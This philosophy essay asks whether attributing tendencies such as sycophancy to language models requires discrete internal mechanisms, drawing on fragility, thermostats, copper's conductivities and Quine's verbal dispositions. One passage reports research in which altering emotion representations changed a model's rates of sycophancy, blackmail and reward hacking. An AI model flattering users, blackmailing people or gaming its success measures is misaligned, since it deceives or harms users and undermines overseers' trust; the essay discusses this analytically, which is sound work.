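# Whether dispositional attributions to AI systems require discrete underlying mechanisms

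## Dispositions, their causal bases and the question about AI systems

Someone who says "this model tends to agree with its user" is attributing a disposition to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A disposition is a property in virtue of which a thing would behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Fragility is the standard example, and others include solubility, elasticity and a short temper. Philosophers have argued for about a century over what such attributions mean and what must hold for them to be true, mostly using glasses, salts and electrons as examples. People now make the same kind of attribution to trained AI systems every day, saying that a model flatters users, refuses too much or gives in as soon as the user objects.

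The claim that a model tends to agree with users could be true in two ways. The model may contain a part or an internal state that produces agreement and does nothing else, which an engineer could in principle find and remove. Or the agreement may come from the same machinery that writes recipes and corrects grammar. People who talk about a model's tendencies rarely say which they mean. The difference matters to anyone who wants to remove the flattery and keep the politeness, because only the first possibility suggests that doing so is a matter of finding the right part.

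### A glass and its fragility

A glass is disposed to shatter when someone strikes it. The blow is the *stimulus condition* of the disposition and the shattering is its *manifestation*. A glass that sits in a cupboard for forty years is fragile the whole time. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, treat it as a platitude that having a disposition does not entail ever manifesting it. A disposition that a thing has but is not manifesting is a *latent tendency*, and in this sense nearly all of a language model's tendencies are latent nearly all the time. Friend and Kimpton-Nye also count "tends to" among the English phrases that attribute dispositions, and in their view a speaker can use such phrases honestly without committing to any deep metaphysical position. The vocabulary also applies to artificial objects. Giannotti, in *Is There a Metaphysically Robust Distinction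 Between Natural and Artificial Dispositions?*, includes face-recognition systems and aircraft autopilots, along with glasses and electrons, among the things that have dispositions.

The obvious way to spell out an attribution is with a conditional about what would happen. Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis:

> x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M if C.

M stands for the manifestation and C for the stimulus condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis. The "would" is essential. If the sentence only ruled out that a thing is struck and stays whole, it would be true of an iron pot that nobody ever hits. The analysis has counterexamples, because packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking (a mask) and a device can add or remove a disposition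 just as the stimulus arrives (a fink). Vetter (2013) reports in *Multi-track dispositions* that most philosophers now think the analysis is false as it stands. But Handfield observes in *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes* that even sceptics usually concede that a true conditional of this sort can point to a disposition.

For a language model, the conditional is unusually easy to test. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines a counterfactual output as one the model might have given to a different prompt. On the paper's "simple semantics", the probabilities of such outputs do not depend on what the model actually answered the first time, so a researcher can estimate them by running the model repeatedly on the other prompt. A fragile glass can be tested only once, because the test breaks it. Since chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, their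 answers vary, and the claim that a model "would agree" becomes a claim about how often it would agree.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that, for dispositions in general, x is disposed to M in C if x would M in a suitable proportion of the fully specific situations that count as C. This allows one thing to be more disposed to M than another, which fits how people compare models. But someone has to decide which situations count and how much weight each gets, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is unlikely to be easy. For example, a model might agree with mistaken users 30% of the time on one set of prompts and at a different rate on another.

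Different actions by the user may also prompt different responses from the model, which may endorse a political opinion, withdraw a correct sum when the user objects, or praise a bad poem. If these belong to a single disposition, it is a *multi-track* one, meaning that it has several pairs of stimulus condition and manifestation. Vetter argues that fragility is like this, and her argument also applies here. If a single conditional captured fragility, all fragile things would satisfy it, interference aside, and every manifestation of fragility would be an instance of it. "If x were hit with a hammer, x would break" meets the first requirement but not the second, because a glass that breaks when it falls on the floor has also manifested its fragility. "If x were stressed, x would break" covers the fall and every other cause of breakage, but it is false of many fragile things. For example, carrying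 a vase into a colder room stresses it without breaking it.

Sungho Choi's reply, *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions* (2025), objects that Vetter never says when two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of the same disposition. The objection matters here because anyone who asks whether each disposition has its own mechanism must first count dispositions. The count has to come from the behaviour and from the words people use for it. If dispositions were counted by their mechanisms, so that writing a poem and doing a sum belonged together if and only if the same part of the model produced both, "one mechanism per disposition" would be true by definition and would tell us nothing about the model.

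### What lies behind the behaviour

A glass may break because its atomic structure is irregular, and another fragile thing because the bonds between its molecules are weak. Such a property is the *causal basis* of the disposition. In *Three theses about dispositions* (1982), Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson define the causal basis as the property or complex of properties that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. If a disposition manifests only with some probability, as a chatbot's dispositions do, the basis has to be sufficient for that probability. Because different structures can make different things fragile, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson conclude that fragility is not identical with any of those structures. The disposition is often described as a causal role and the basis as whatever fills it, a description Friend and Kimpton-Nye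 find illuminating.

So we can infer rather little about the inside of a thing from a disposition attributed to it. Daniel Dennett makes the point with a bank statement in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, an essay on Ryle's theory of mind. The balance on the statement expresses a multi-track disposition of the bank to honour the customer's payments up to a certain sum, charge for the account at a certain rate, hand out notes from its cash machines, and so on without any clear end. It does not describe containers and machines inside the bank. How the bank keeps track of all the things it is disposed to do for the customer is a separate matter, for technicians.

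Attributing a disposition gives little information, which also limits what it can explain. Molière mocked the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". TheE explanation "the model agreed because it is sycophantic" has the same weakness (sycophancy is the researchers' word for the tendency to agree and flatter). It rules out a fluke but doesn't identify what in the model caused the agreement.

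### Weights, activations and training

A language model is an artificial neural network, and Millière and Buckner (2026) give a short account of how one works in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, and each connection between them has a number called a *weight*. The model first turns the text into numbers, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and passes them from layer to layer. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The results are called *activations*, and the network computes them afresh for every input. If activations of 3 and 4 reach a neuron through weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A neuron whose function turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged then passes on 2.

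Training sets the weights. The network predicts the next token of some text, a formula called the loss function measures the error, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. This happens over millions or billions of examples. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. No one writes in a rule about agreeing with users at any stage. If the first weight in the example moves from 2 to 1, the sum becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the neuron passes on zero. The same change also alters the sum for every other input on which the first activation is not zero.

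Most of a network's weights take part in most of its outputs, because each token goes through every layer and each layer uses its connections whatever the text is about. The network has no step at which it looks up the weights for flattery or for French. In some large models, each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, so no single token uses most of the weights, but each block still processes a wide variety of texts.

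A weight can take part in the arithmetic, however, and have little or no effect on the output. A weight multiplied by an activation of zero contributes nothing, and many other contributions are tiny or cancel out. Researchers who look for mechanisms in networks want to find the parts that make the difference. Millière and Buckner describe their usual target, a "circuit", as a subset of the network that is causally responsible for its behaviour on some task, and they cite work that found such circuits for subject-verb agreement. The natural units need not be neurons, since a layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activation (superposition). Some of a model's tendencies may therefore have mechanisms of their own, even though all of them draw on one set of weights.

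### Three questions and a thermostat

"Does the attribution require a discrete underlying mechanism?" runs together three questions:

1. Does it require any causal basis at all?
2. Does it require a basis that serves no other disposition?
3. Does it require that the disposition be separable from others, so that someone could change it by acting on the system while the others stay as they were?

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that dispositions must have causal bases. Suppose earlier events determine everything that happens, and somebody knocks an object. The object is either determined to break or determined not to. If it is determined not to break, they say, it was never fragile. If it is determined to break, something sufficient for the breaking came before, and that includes a basis in the object. But a glass protected by packing seems fragile even though it is determined not to break,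 which casts doubt on their claim that such an object was never fragile.

In *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, Hoffman defends the more demanding claim that, necessarily, a physical object with a disposition has it in virtue of some intrinsic characteristic. One objection he considers, from J. L. Mackie, is that two objects might share all their intrinsic properties and still differ in their dispositions. Sydney Shoemaker's example of a front-door key illustrates this. If the lock is changed, the key is no longer disposed to open that door, even though the key itself is the same. The hardest cases are particles such as electrons, which have charge but, as far as physicists can tell, no parts whose arrangement could explain it.

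A language model has billions of weights, and its output follows from them, the input and some random draws. Whatever it does therefore has a causal basis, even if the meaning of the word "disposition" does not guarantee one. A sceptic about separate mechanisms can accept this, because the 1982 definition allows the basis to be a complex of properties, and the entire setting of the weights is such a complex. It could be the basis of every tendency the model has.

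The other two questions are distinct from this one and from each other, as an old thermostat illustrates. It contains a strip made of two metals, which bends as the temperature changes because the metals expand by different amounts. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes an electrical contact and the heating comes on. As the room warms, the strip bends back, the contact opens and the heating goes off. The thermostat therefore has two dispositions, one to switch the heating on in the cold and one to switch it off in the warmth, and the same strip is the causal basis of both. A manufacturer could instead use two strips, one that can only start the heating and one that can only stop it. Both attributions would be equally true of either device, and the householder could not tell the two devices apart without opening the case. Attributing the two dispositions to a device therefore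 does not require it to have a discrete mechanism for each, though other claims about it might.

One might expect dispositions with a shared basis to stand or fall together, and under some interventions these do. Swap the strip for plain steel and both are gone. Turn the dial and both switching temperatures move. But fit a small catch that holds the contact shut once it has closed, and the thermostat still turns the heating on when the room cools and no longer turns it off. The two dispositions are separable after all, with one strip behind both. (Someone could object that the strip still bends away and the catch merely masks its effect. That is true of the strip. The thermostat, catch included, has lost the disposition.)

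Inferring that a disposition can be changed separately because it has a discrete mechanism is safer than inferring the reverse. If a disposition has its own mechanism, removing that mechanism should change that disposition and leave the others alone, unless a backup takes over. Repeated failure to change one tendency without changing another is therefore some evidence against discrete mechanisms, provided the tools were precise enough to target them, while success is only weak evidence for them. Two dispositions can also be correctly attributed to an object even when it seems impossible to separate them. A glass that breaks under a blow of eight newtons also breaks under one of nine. Probably no treatment would remove its disposition to break at nine newtons and leave its disposition to break at eight, yet the glass has both.

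Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, cites work in which researchers altered the internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. This changed the model's rates of sycophancy, blackmail and reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success on a task. The result is good evidence that the representations are among the causes of the sycophancy. Counting sycophantic answers could not have established this because, as Zare notes, the same output can arise from different internal organisations. The result is weaker evidence that the three behaviours share a causal basis. Different emotion representations might drive different behaviours, and even if one representation drives all three, some other intervention, like the catch, might change only one of them.

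A defender of discrete mechanisms can still object that the thermostat is an unfair example, because switching on in the cold and switching off in the warmth are two tracks of a single disposition, to keep the room at a steady temperature, and that disposition has a single basis, the bimetallic strip. This is a reasonable description of the thermostat, and nothing in its behaviour rules it out. It is much harder to find a single disposition that covers both an AI system's praise for a user's bad poem and its refusal to explain how to make a poison.

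## A metal: several dispositions from the same electrons

A copper bar has two dispositions that are harder to redescribe as one than the thermostat's were. It carries an electric current when connected to a battery, and if one end is held in a flame, the other end soon gets too hot to touch. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, gives electrical and thermal conductivity as an example of two different dispositions that have the same causal basis in metals. The example supports her more general remark that dispositions and causal bases do not typically match one to one.

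Copper conducts both electricity and heat through the same loose electrons. Each copper atom gives up about one electron, which can then travel through the whole bar. A battery makes these electrons drift in one direction, carrying their charge with them. When a flame heats one end of the bar, the electrons there have more energy on average, and they carry that energy along the bar as they mix with electrons from the cold end. About as many electrons travel one way as the other, so there is hardly any net movement of charge.

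### The three theses

*Three theses about dispositions* argues that dispositions are not simply facts about what underlies them. If that is right, the copper's conductivities are not simply facts about its electrons. The paper's *causal thesis*, already discussed, is that every disposition must have a causal basis. Its *distinctness thesis* is that the basis is a different property from the disposition, and its *impotence thesis* is that the disposition itself causes nothing.

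The doubts about the causal thesis hardly affect copper, since physicists know what makes it conduct. The distinctness thesis is more contentious. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, reports two reasons that Prior, Pargetter and Jackson give for it. One is the earlier argument that different structures make different things fragile. The other applies even to a disposition with only one basis. It uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's idea of a *rigid designator*, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. Suppose that "brittleness" and the name of some microstructure are both rigid. If they refer to the same property, they do so in every possible situation, and nothing could have had one without the other. But a different microstructure could have made things brittle, so brittleness is not that microstructure.

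Bucknell (2015), in *Dispositions*, objects that this argument confuses how we pick out a property with what the property is. We pick out brittleness by what brittle things would do if struck, but it does not follow that this behaviour is part of the property's nature. Similarly, I might explain which red I mean by pointing at a postbox, but that shade would still exist if someone painted the postbox green. The objection seems fair to me, and it makes an argument without rigid designators more attractive.

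### The argument from a shared basis

A shared basis supplies such an argument. Its target is the *identity theory*, the view that each disposition is identical with its causal basis. Applied to the copper bar, the argument runs as follows:

1. The bar's electrical conductivity is identical with its causal basis.
2. The bar's thermal conductivity is identical with its causal basis.
3. The two have the same causal basis, namely the free electrons and the way they move.
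4. So electrical conductivity and thermal conductivity are the same disposition.
5. But they are two dispositions.

Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4, because things identical with the same thing are identical with each other. Step 5 contradicts step 4, so steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 cannot all be true. If steps 3 and 5 are true, at least one of the conductivities is not identical with its basis. There is no reason to treat the two conductivities differently, so presumably neither is identical with its basis.

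Physics gives step 3 unusually precise support. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that metals which conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, in nearly the same ratio for different metals at the same temperature. Ludvig Lorenz later added that the ratio rises in proportion to the temperature. The result is the Wiedemann–Franz law:

> κ/σ = LT

Here κ is the thermal conductivity, σ the electrical conductivity, T the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and L a constant that is nearly the same for all metals. A simple model of the electrons explains why. Let n be the number of free electrons per cubic metre, m the mass of an electron, e its charge, τ the average time between its collisions, and k Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Then

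> σ = ne²τ/m  and  κ = π²nk²Tτ/3m

When we divide κ by σ, we cancel n, τ and m, the only quantities in this model that differ from one metal to another, and are left with (π²/3)(k/e)²T. The constant L = (π²/3)(k/e)² is about 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ watt-ohms per square kelvin.

At room temperature (293 K), copper's electrical conductivity is roughly 5.96 × 10⁷ siemens per metre. The law therefore gives a thermal conductivity of 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ × 5.96 × 10⁷ × 293, or about 426 watts per metre-kelvin. The measured value is about 400, which is about 6% lower. Much of the gap comes from the model's assumption that collisions hinder the flow of heat and the flow of charge equally. A collision with a vibrating atom can take a little energy from an electron without turning it around, which reduces the flow of heat more than the flow of charge.

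A match this close would be a strange coincidence if heat and charge travelled through copper by unrelated means. Mixing other metals into the copper lowers both conductivities, as one would expect if they had a shared basis. Brass with about 30% zinc conducts both electricity and heat between a quarter and a third as well as pure copper, because the zinc atoms scatter the electrons and shorten τ, which appears in both formulas.

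Diamond is the best evidence for step 5. A good diamond conducts heat about five times as well as copper, at around 2,000 watts per metre-kelvin, but it is an electrical insulator. If we put an electrical conductivity of 10⁻¹¹ siemens per metre, a generous figure for pure diamond, into the Wiedemann–Franz law, we get a thermal conductivity below 10⁻¹⁶ watts per metre-kelvin. The law fails because it describes heat carried by electrons, and diamond has almost no free electrons. Vibrations carry the heat instead, and they pass through the crystal easily because its atoms are light and its bonds stiff. If electrical and thermal conductivity were the same property, anything that had one would have the other to the same degree, and diamond does not. Thermal conductivity also has a different basis in diamond than in copper, so the two materials provide a real case of the many-bases argument that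 Prior, Pargetter and Jackson make about fragility.

Two dispositions can therefore rise and fall together in one material and vary independently in another. Similarly, two tendencies of a language model that always change together may still be distinct tendencies that this particular model happens to produce by the same means.

The conductivities can even come apart within the copper bar. Warm it from 293 K to 373 K, the boiling point of water. The atoms vibrate more, the electrons collide more often, and the electrical conductivity falls by about a quarter. The thermal conductivity falls by only a few per cent at most, because each electron now carries more heat, which nearly makes up for the extra collisions. The law holds throughout, since T rises by about as much as σ falls. As with the thermostat, the shared basis doesn't keep the two dispositions from being separable. (Someone could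 build the temperature into the stimulus condition and say that the bar always had the disposition to conduct less electricity when warm. But an engineer who needs a poorer electrical conductor at the same thermal conductivity has still found a way to get one.)

### Replies from the identity theory

David Armstrong would accept step 4 and deny step 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a disposition is by definition the property that plays a certain causal role, and that the basis is in fact what plays it, so the disposition is the basis. He considered this identity contingent. If another property had played the role, the disposition would have been that property. In copper, then, "electrical conductivity" and "thermal conductivity" are two descriptions of one property, much as "the mayor" and "the owner of the bakery" may describe one person. He called the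 distinction between dispositional and other properties a verbal one that "cuts no ontological ice". Quine held a related view, that a disposition is a physical property that science has only partly identified.

On this reply, thermal conductivity has to be one property in copper and a different one in diamond, where vibrations rather than electrons carry the heat. Yet engineers measure both in the same units and rank them on a single scale, and when they say that diamond conducts heat better than copper, they seem to be comparing a single property. Armstrong can consistently reply that the two materials merely satisfy the same description, but he then gives up the claim that a word like "conductivity" names a single property wherever it applies.

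Stephen Mumford tries to avoid the problem by identifying instances of dispositions, rather than kinds, with structures. On his view, the conductivity of a particular metal bar or diamond is identical with that object's structure, but conductivity in general is not identical with any structure. This works well for dispositions that have different bases in different objects, but less well when two dispositions of one object share a basis. If a bar's electrical and thermal conductivity are each identical with the same state of its electrons, they are identical with each other. Mumford would then have to say that one instance can belong to two different properties.

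Elizabeth Prior complained that it is unclear what a "property instance" could be if that were so. The complaint has more force for copper than for fragile glasses. When the bar warmed up, its electrical conductivity fell by a quarter, but its thermal conductivity did not. If there is only one instance, it both fell by a quarter and did not. Mumford's best answer is probably that the electrons' state changed only once, and that the fall belongs to our two ways of measuring that state. But then property instances do not rise or fall in the way we ordinarily say conductivities do.

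Identifying dispositions with their bases is also difficult when one object has a single disposition with two bases. J. L. Mackie's example is a piece of cloth that absorbs water both into its fibres and into the spaces between them. If the cloth's absorbency is identical with each of these structures, the structures are identical with each other, which they are not. Identifying it with the two structures together faces a different problem, because a quick dab could leave water in the spaces before any has entered the fibres. The cloth would then have absorbed water without any contribution from the fibres, so the combination as a whole would not have been at work. One could also say that the cloth has two finer dispositions, to absorb into fibres and to absorb into spaces. But anyone who accepts that answer could have distinguished conductivity-by-electrons from conductivity-by-vibrations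 in the same way, and would not have needed to move from kinds to instances.

A defender of the identity theory can also reject step 3 by arguing that a more careful description reveals two bases. The formulas offer some support. The electron's charge appears only in the formula for σ, while temperature and Boltzmann's constant appear explicitly only in the formula for κ. Vibrations also carry a small part of the heat, even in copper. Kistler defines a causal basis as all the object's intrinsic properties that help to bring about the manifestation, and on that definition he expects an object's different dispositions generally to have different bases. He assumes a common basis only where dispositions are inseparable, meaning that anything with one of them has all the others. The two conductivities are not inseparable, since diamond conducts heat well but electricity poorly.

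This reply is the most successful at blocking the argument, because if the bases differ at all, the identity theorist can identify each conductivity with its own basis. But these bases are not discrete mechanisms. They share the number of electrons, their mass and the time between their collisions, and they differ mostly in which properties of the same electrons we list. An engineer cannot remove the electrons that carry current and leave those that carry heat. If we describe bases finely enough, every disposition will have its own, but only because we have chosen to count them that way.

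Another way to avoid the problem is to deny that dispositions are properties, which would mean they are neither identical with their bases nor distinct properties. Mellor (2000), in *The semantics and ontology of dispositions*, concludes that fragility is not a real property, though temperature is. But it would be hard to class conductivity with fragility, because conductivity has precise values and appears in a law of nature, as temperature does. The question of how conductivity relates to the electrons therefore remains.

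### Roles and what fills them

Prior and Jackson hold that a disposition is a *second-order* property, the property of having some other property that plays a certain causal role. On this view, electrical conductivity is the property of having some property that makes charge flow under a voltage, and thermal conductivity is the property of having some property that makes heat flow under a temperature difference. In copper, the free electrons fill both roles. In diamond, vibrations of the crystal fill the thermal role, and nothing fills the electrical one. The view covers both materials without making an exception for either.

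David Lewis's 1997 analysis of dispositions has a similar structure. Slightly simplified, it is:

> x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M.

Lewis added the clause about keeping B to deal with finks, which remove the basis just as the stimulus arrives. For the copper bar, the important words are "has an intrinsic property B". Attributing both conductivities to the bar says that some property of the bar plays the electrical role and some property of it plays the thermal role. These could be the same property or different ones, just as "someone here speaks French" and "someone here plays the piano" could be true of one person or two. Lewis's analysis therefore leaves the number of mechanisms open for the bar, as it did for the thermostat.

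The view's drawback is the impotence thesis, which says that a disposition does not cause its manifestation. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that, as far as the object's properties are concerned, the causal basis is enough to explain the manifestation, so a disposition distinct from that basis contributes nothing. On this account, the electrons and the voltage explain the current in the bar, and the bar's conductivity plays no causal role. Critics find this hard to believe, since we ordinarily say that a cable carried the current safely because it conducts well.

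The argument explicitly assumes that an effect cannot have two sufficient causes at once. Jonathan Schaffer replies that such cases are routine. When a big rock breaks a window, either half of the rock might have been enough, and both halves helped break it. McKitrick describes a scale that shows whether a package weighs more than 20 pounds. When a 21-pound package sets it off, she sees no reason to choose between the package's weighing 21 pounds and its weighing more than 20 as the cause, because the first entails the second. If only one property in such a series could be the cause, we would also have to decide whether a cape provoked a bull by being crimson, red or coloured, and she doubts that there is a correct answer.

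McKitrick's examples seem closer to copper than Schaffer's rock does, because a bar's conductivity is not another part of the bar acting alongside the electrons. Given the laws of nature, a bar with electrons like these conducts, and McKitrick allows that such a connection through laws can link properties in the way she needs. If she is right, conductivity can help to explain the current without a mechanism separate from the electrons. Even if Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right that only the electrons cause the current, the same electrons can still underlie both dispositions. The dispute over whether dispositions are causally impotent therefore makes little difference to how many mechanisms the bar must contain.

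### Charge, and dispositions with no separate basis

The electrons have dispositions of their own. Kistler lists four that come with electric charge. A charged object is disposed to undergo a force in an electric field, to attract an object of opposite charge, to undergo a different force when it moves through a magnetic field, and to act as a small magnet when it travels in a circle. He counts these as four dispositions because they have different stimulus conditions and different manifestations. Unlike the two conductivities, they always occur together, so anything that has one has all four.

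Kistler takes this to show that a single property, charge, underlies all four dispositions. Charge cannot be identical with each of them, since they differ from one another, and it is no more closely connected to one than to the rest. The reasoning resembles the argument from a shared basis, but he draws a milder conclusion. He thinks the word "disposition" belongs to the way we describe things, and that one real property can make many such descriptions true, so the four dispositions are not properties additional to charge.

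Alexander Bird has argued that a disposition with several tracks is only a bundle of single-track dispositions, so nothing further is needed behind them. Kistler replies that this does not explain why the members of the bundle always occur together. He adds that physicists might have known about the first three dispositions of charged things before they discovered the fourth. They would then have learned something new about charge, whereas if charge had just been the bundle of three, they would have started talking about a different property. This is a good reason to look for a common basis when dispositions cannot be separated, but it is less helpful when they merely tend to occur together, as the conductivities do in metals.

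McKitrick argues that charge need not have a further basis. She defines a *bare disposition* as a disposition with no causal basis distinct from itself. Being a fragile glass is not quite the same property as being fragile, but nobody would call it a separate basis of fragility. She therefore suggests that two properties are not distinct, in this sense, if having one entails having the other. A bare disposition could still cause its manifestation, in which case it would be its own causal basis. She notes that it would then explain its manifestation, not itself.

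Some philosophers rule out bare dispositions by defining a disposition as the property of having some distinct property that would cause the manifestation. McKitrick finds this unconvincing, because when we attribute a disposition we seem to care most about how the thing would interact with other things, and much less about what it is like inside. Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar object to bare dispositions for a different reason. If a glass were barely fragile, it would break if struck, but nothing else about the glass would make this true. They find such brute truths unacceptable. McKitrick denies that bare dispositions commit her to brute facts of this kind, and adds that anyone who already accepts bare dispositions has little reason to be troubled by such facts.

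Her positive evidence is the electron, whose charge has no known underlying structure. P. F. Strawson observed that force, mass and charge, which we might expect such explanations to end with, themselves seem to be dispositions. Neil Williams replies that an electron's lack of parts shows only that its dispositions do not depend on an arrangement of parts. They might still depend on some other property of the electron as a whole. Physicists describe electrons by what they do because the only way to learn about them is to hit them with other things and watch the result.

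Williams may be right that a hidden basis is possible, but no experiment so far requires one, and McKitrick needs only the possibility that there is none. If there is none, an electron has several dispositions with no mechanism behind any of them, shared or separate, beyond the charge itself. The copper bar's conductivities, by contrast, do have a basis, and we know a good deal about it only because physicists studied electrons as well as measuring how well metals conduct.

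## A speaker: Quine on unlimited verbal dispositions in a finite brain

A copper bar has two conductivities that depend on one population of free electrons, but an English speaker has far more dispositions. She will say yes or no if asked whether seven is more than six, whether penguins can fly or whether it is raining, and the same goes for countless sentences that nobody has ever put to her. Philosophers call saying yes to a sentence *assent* and saying no *dissent*. W. V. Quine built much of his philosophy of language on dispositions to assent and dissent, and he also thought that every disposition is a physical state of the thing that has it. He therefore has to explain how one finite brain can have a disposition for every sentence its owner could judge.

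### Naming a state by its symptoms

Quine distrusted most claims about what would have happened. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) takes two examples from Nelson Goodman: "If Caesar were in command, he would use the atom bomb" and "If Caesar were in command, he would use catapults." Either can sound right, depending on how much of the modern world the speaker imagines Caesar to know about, and no fact about Caesar makes one correct rather than the other.

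We are confident that a dry lump of sugar would dissolve in water because other lumps have dissolved, and we think this one has the structure that made them dissolve. Quine suggests that when we call the dry lump soluble, we may be saying that it has such a structure. People talked about solubility long before chemists could explain it, but in his view they already assumed that some hidden trait of the sugar was responsible, which they could name by its effect. Similarly, he holds that "some subtle neural condition" that a person acquired in learning the language disposes her to assent to a sentence.

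In *Replies* (1968), a set of answers to his critics, Quine explains belief in terms of dispositions. He treats accepting a sentence as a disposition to assent to it, and he calls a disposition "a hypothetical state of the internal mechanism". The state is hypothetical because we infer it from behaviour before anyone can describe it. He kept this account in *The Roots of Reference* (1973), and in *Mind and Verbal Dispositions* (1975) he compared dispositions to behave with ailments that doctors identify by their symptoms.

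Verhaegh's *Mental States are like Diseases* quotes a longer version of the comparison from lectures Quine gave in 1980. A doctor can diagnose a disease from its signs while the germ is still unknown, but sometimes there turns out to be no disease. Doctors once diagnosed "the vapours" in patients who fainted or felt low, but the cases had no single germ or other uniform cause. Quine thought that some of the mental states we attribute to people are like the vapours. On his view, an attribution is partly a guess about what is inside. Someone who calls a language model sycophantic is guessing that its flattery and its agreement have a common cause, and she could be wrong even if every transcript looked as she expected.

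Gilbert Ryle saw no such bet. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he argued that to have a disposition is to be bound or liable to do certain things in certain circumstances, not to be in a particular state. On his view, calling a glass brittle licenses listeners to predict that it will break if a stone hits it. This view explains Dennett's comparison with a bank balance. Ryle did not deny that glasses have molecules or that people have brains, only that talk of brittleness or vanity is about them. Quine, by contrast, thought the behaviour needed explaining. In remarks that Verhaegh collects, he says that behaviour manifests mental states and that the explanation ultimately belongs to neurology.

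Ryle's account fits everyday practice, since we call people short-tempered without examining their brains. Quine's account makes better sense of discovery. When chemists worked out why sugar dissolves, they seemed to learn more about its solubility, but on Ryle's account they were learning about something else. Quine's account also handles liars more easily. Quine notes in *Word and Object* that people who cannot speak and people who lie both pose problems for the idea that believing something is being disposed to assent to it. But if the disposition is a neural state, a liar can be in that state while another state masks it. Ryle would have to add predictions about what the liar would say if he had no reason to lie.

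### More sentences than the brain has parts

Quine writes of "the infinite totality of sentences" in a speaker's language. It is infinite because we can always make a longer sentence, for instance by joining two with "and". This leads to a problem:

1. A speaker is disposed to assent to or dissent from unlimitedly many sentences.
2. Each of these dispositions is a state of a mechanism in her brain.
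3. Each has a mechanism that serves no other disposition.
4. A brain has room for only finitely many separate mechanisms.

These cannot all be true. Quine accepts the first two and could hardly deny the fourth, so he has to give up the third.

The same problem arises with a finite set of sentences. There are 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ sentences like "12,345,678 plus 87,654,321 is 99,999,999", which state the correct total of two whole numbers of up to eight digits. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on common estimates, between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections between them. If each sum needed its own connection, the brain would have enough for at most a tenth of them. Combinations of connections could outnumber the sums, but combinations that overlap already share machinery. The gap is even larger for a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ possible four-token prompts, far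 more than the number of weights in any current model.

A pair of scales shows how one state can support so many dispositions. If the left pan holds a three-kilogram weight, the scales are disposed to tip to the right when someone puts 3.1, four or five kilograms in the other pan, and to stay down on the left for two or 2.9 kilograms. There is a disposition for every weight, and the three kilograms in the left pan help to explain them all.

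The scales can have infinitely many dispositions even within a narrow range, because there are infinitely many weights between three kilograms and four. But only finitely many sentences have fewer than a thousand characters, so a speaker who is disposed to judge infinitely many sentences must be disposed to judge some that are absurdly long.

### The exchange with Chomsky

Noam Chomsky doubted that Quine's theory of learning could account for all these sentences. In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, Chomsky (1969) takes Quine to mean that a person's knowledge of a language is a network of sentences, linked to one another and to stimuli by conditioning, or training by reward and repetition. For example, a child says "red" while looking at something red, the adults approve, and the child forms a habit of saying it. If speakers had to learn every sentence this way, they could know only the sentences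 they had already encountered. Chomsky held that speakers instead develop principles that determine the form and meaning of indefinitely many sentences.

Quine replied that he had never held the "absurd belief" that a speaker's sentences are finite in number and that she generally learns them as wholes. *Word and Object* had described two ways of learning sentences, which it called only a beginning. A child learns some sentences whole, by direct conditioning, and makes others by substituting parts. If she has learned "My foot hurts" and knows "hand" from elsewhere, she can produce "My hand hurts" without being trained on it. Quine also pointed to a 1951 essay in which he had a grammarian list the smallest meaningful parts of a language and describe the constructions that combine them. A finite list and a finite set of constructions can produce infinitely many sentences.

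Quine comes nearest in this exchange to denying that each disposition needs its own mechanism when he writes, in a footnote, that Chomsky wrongly assumes conditioning has to apply to each of the innumerable sentences "as an unstructured whole". He is describing how a speaker acquires her dispositions. We can only infer that they still share a mechanism once she has them, because dispositions acquired by shared means could be stored separately. A clerk, for example, might use one rule to work out ten thousand sums, write down the results and then forget the rule. But no clerk can write down an unlimited number of results. If the sentences really are innumerable and each disposition is a state of a finite brain, at least some of the dispositions must share a mechanism.

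*Word and Object* also mentions children "abstracting and assembling" the parts of sentences they have heard. Chomsky objects that if this means anything more than substitution, the theory is empty until someone specifies the innate abilities that make it possible. Quine said he would welcome innate mechanisms, however elaborate, if Chomsky could make them intelligible. His own theory already included a *quality space*, an inborn tendency to treat some stimuli as more alike than others. Without one, a child who had learned to say "red" at a tomato could not then say it at a fire engine.

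A quality space helps explain how a speaker extends a word to new things, but not how the speaker gets from the words of a new sentence to a verdict on it. Chomsky's complaint seems fair on that point. Quine's reply allows the machinery to be shared but does not describe it.

Chomsky also doubted that a speaker's dispositions were worth listing. The probability that he would utter any given English sentence, he said, was indistinguishable from the probability that he would utter a given Japanese one. Quine answered that he was free to choose more useful dispositions. There is no need to wait for Chomsky to utter a sentence when one can ask him whether he agrees with it. (For a language model, even the first measurement is possible. The model computes a probability for each next token, and multiplying these gives a probability for any sentence in either language.)

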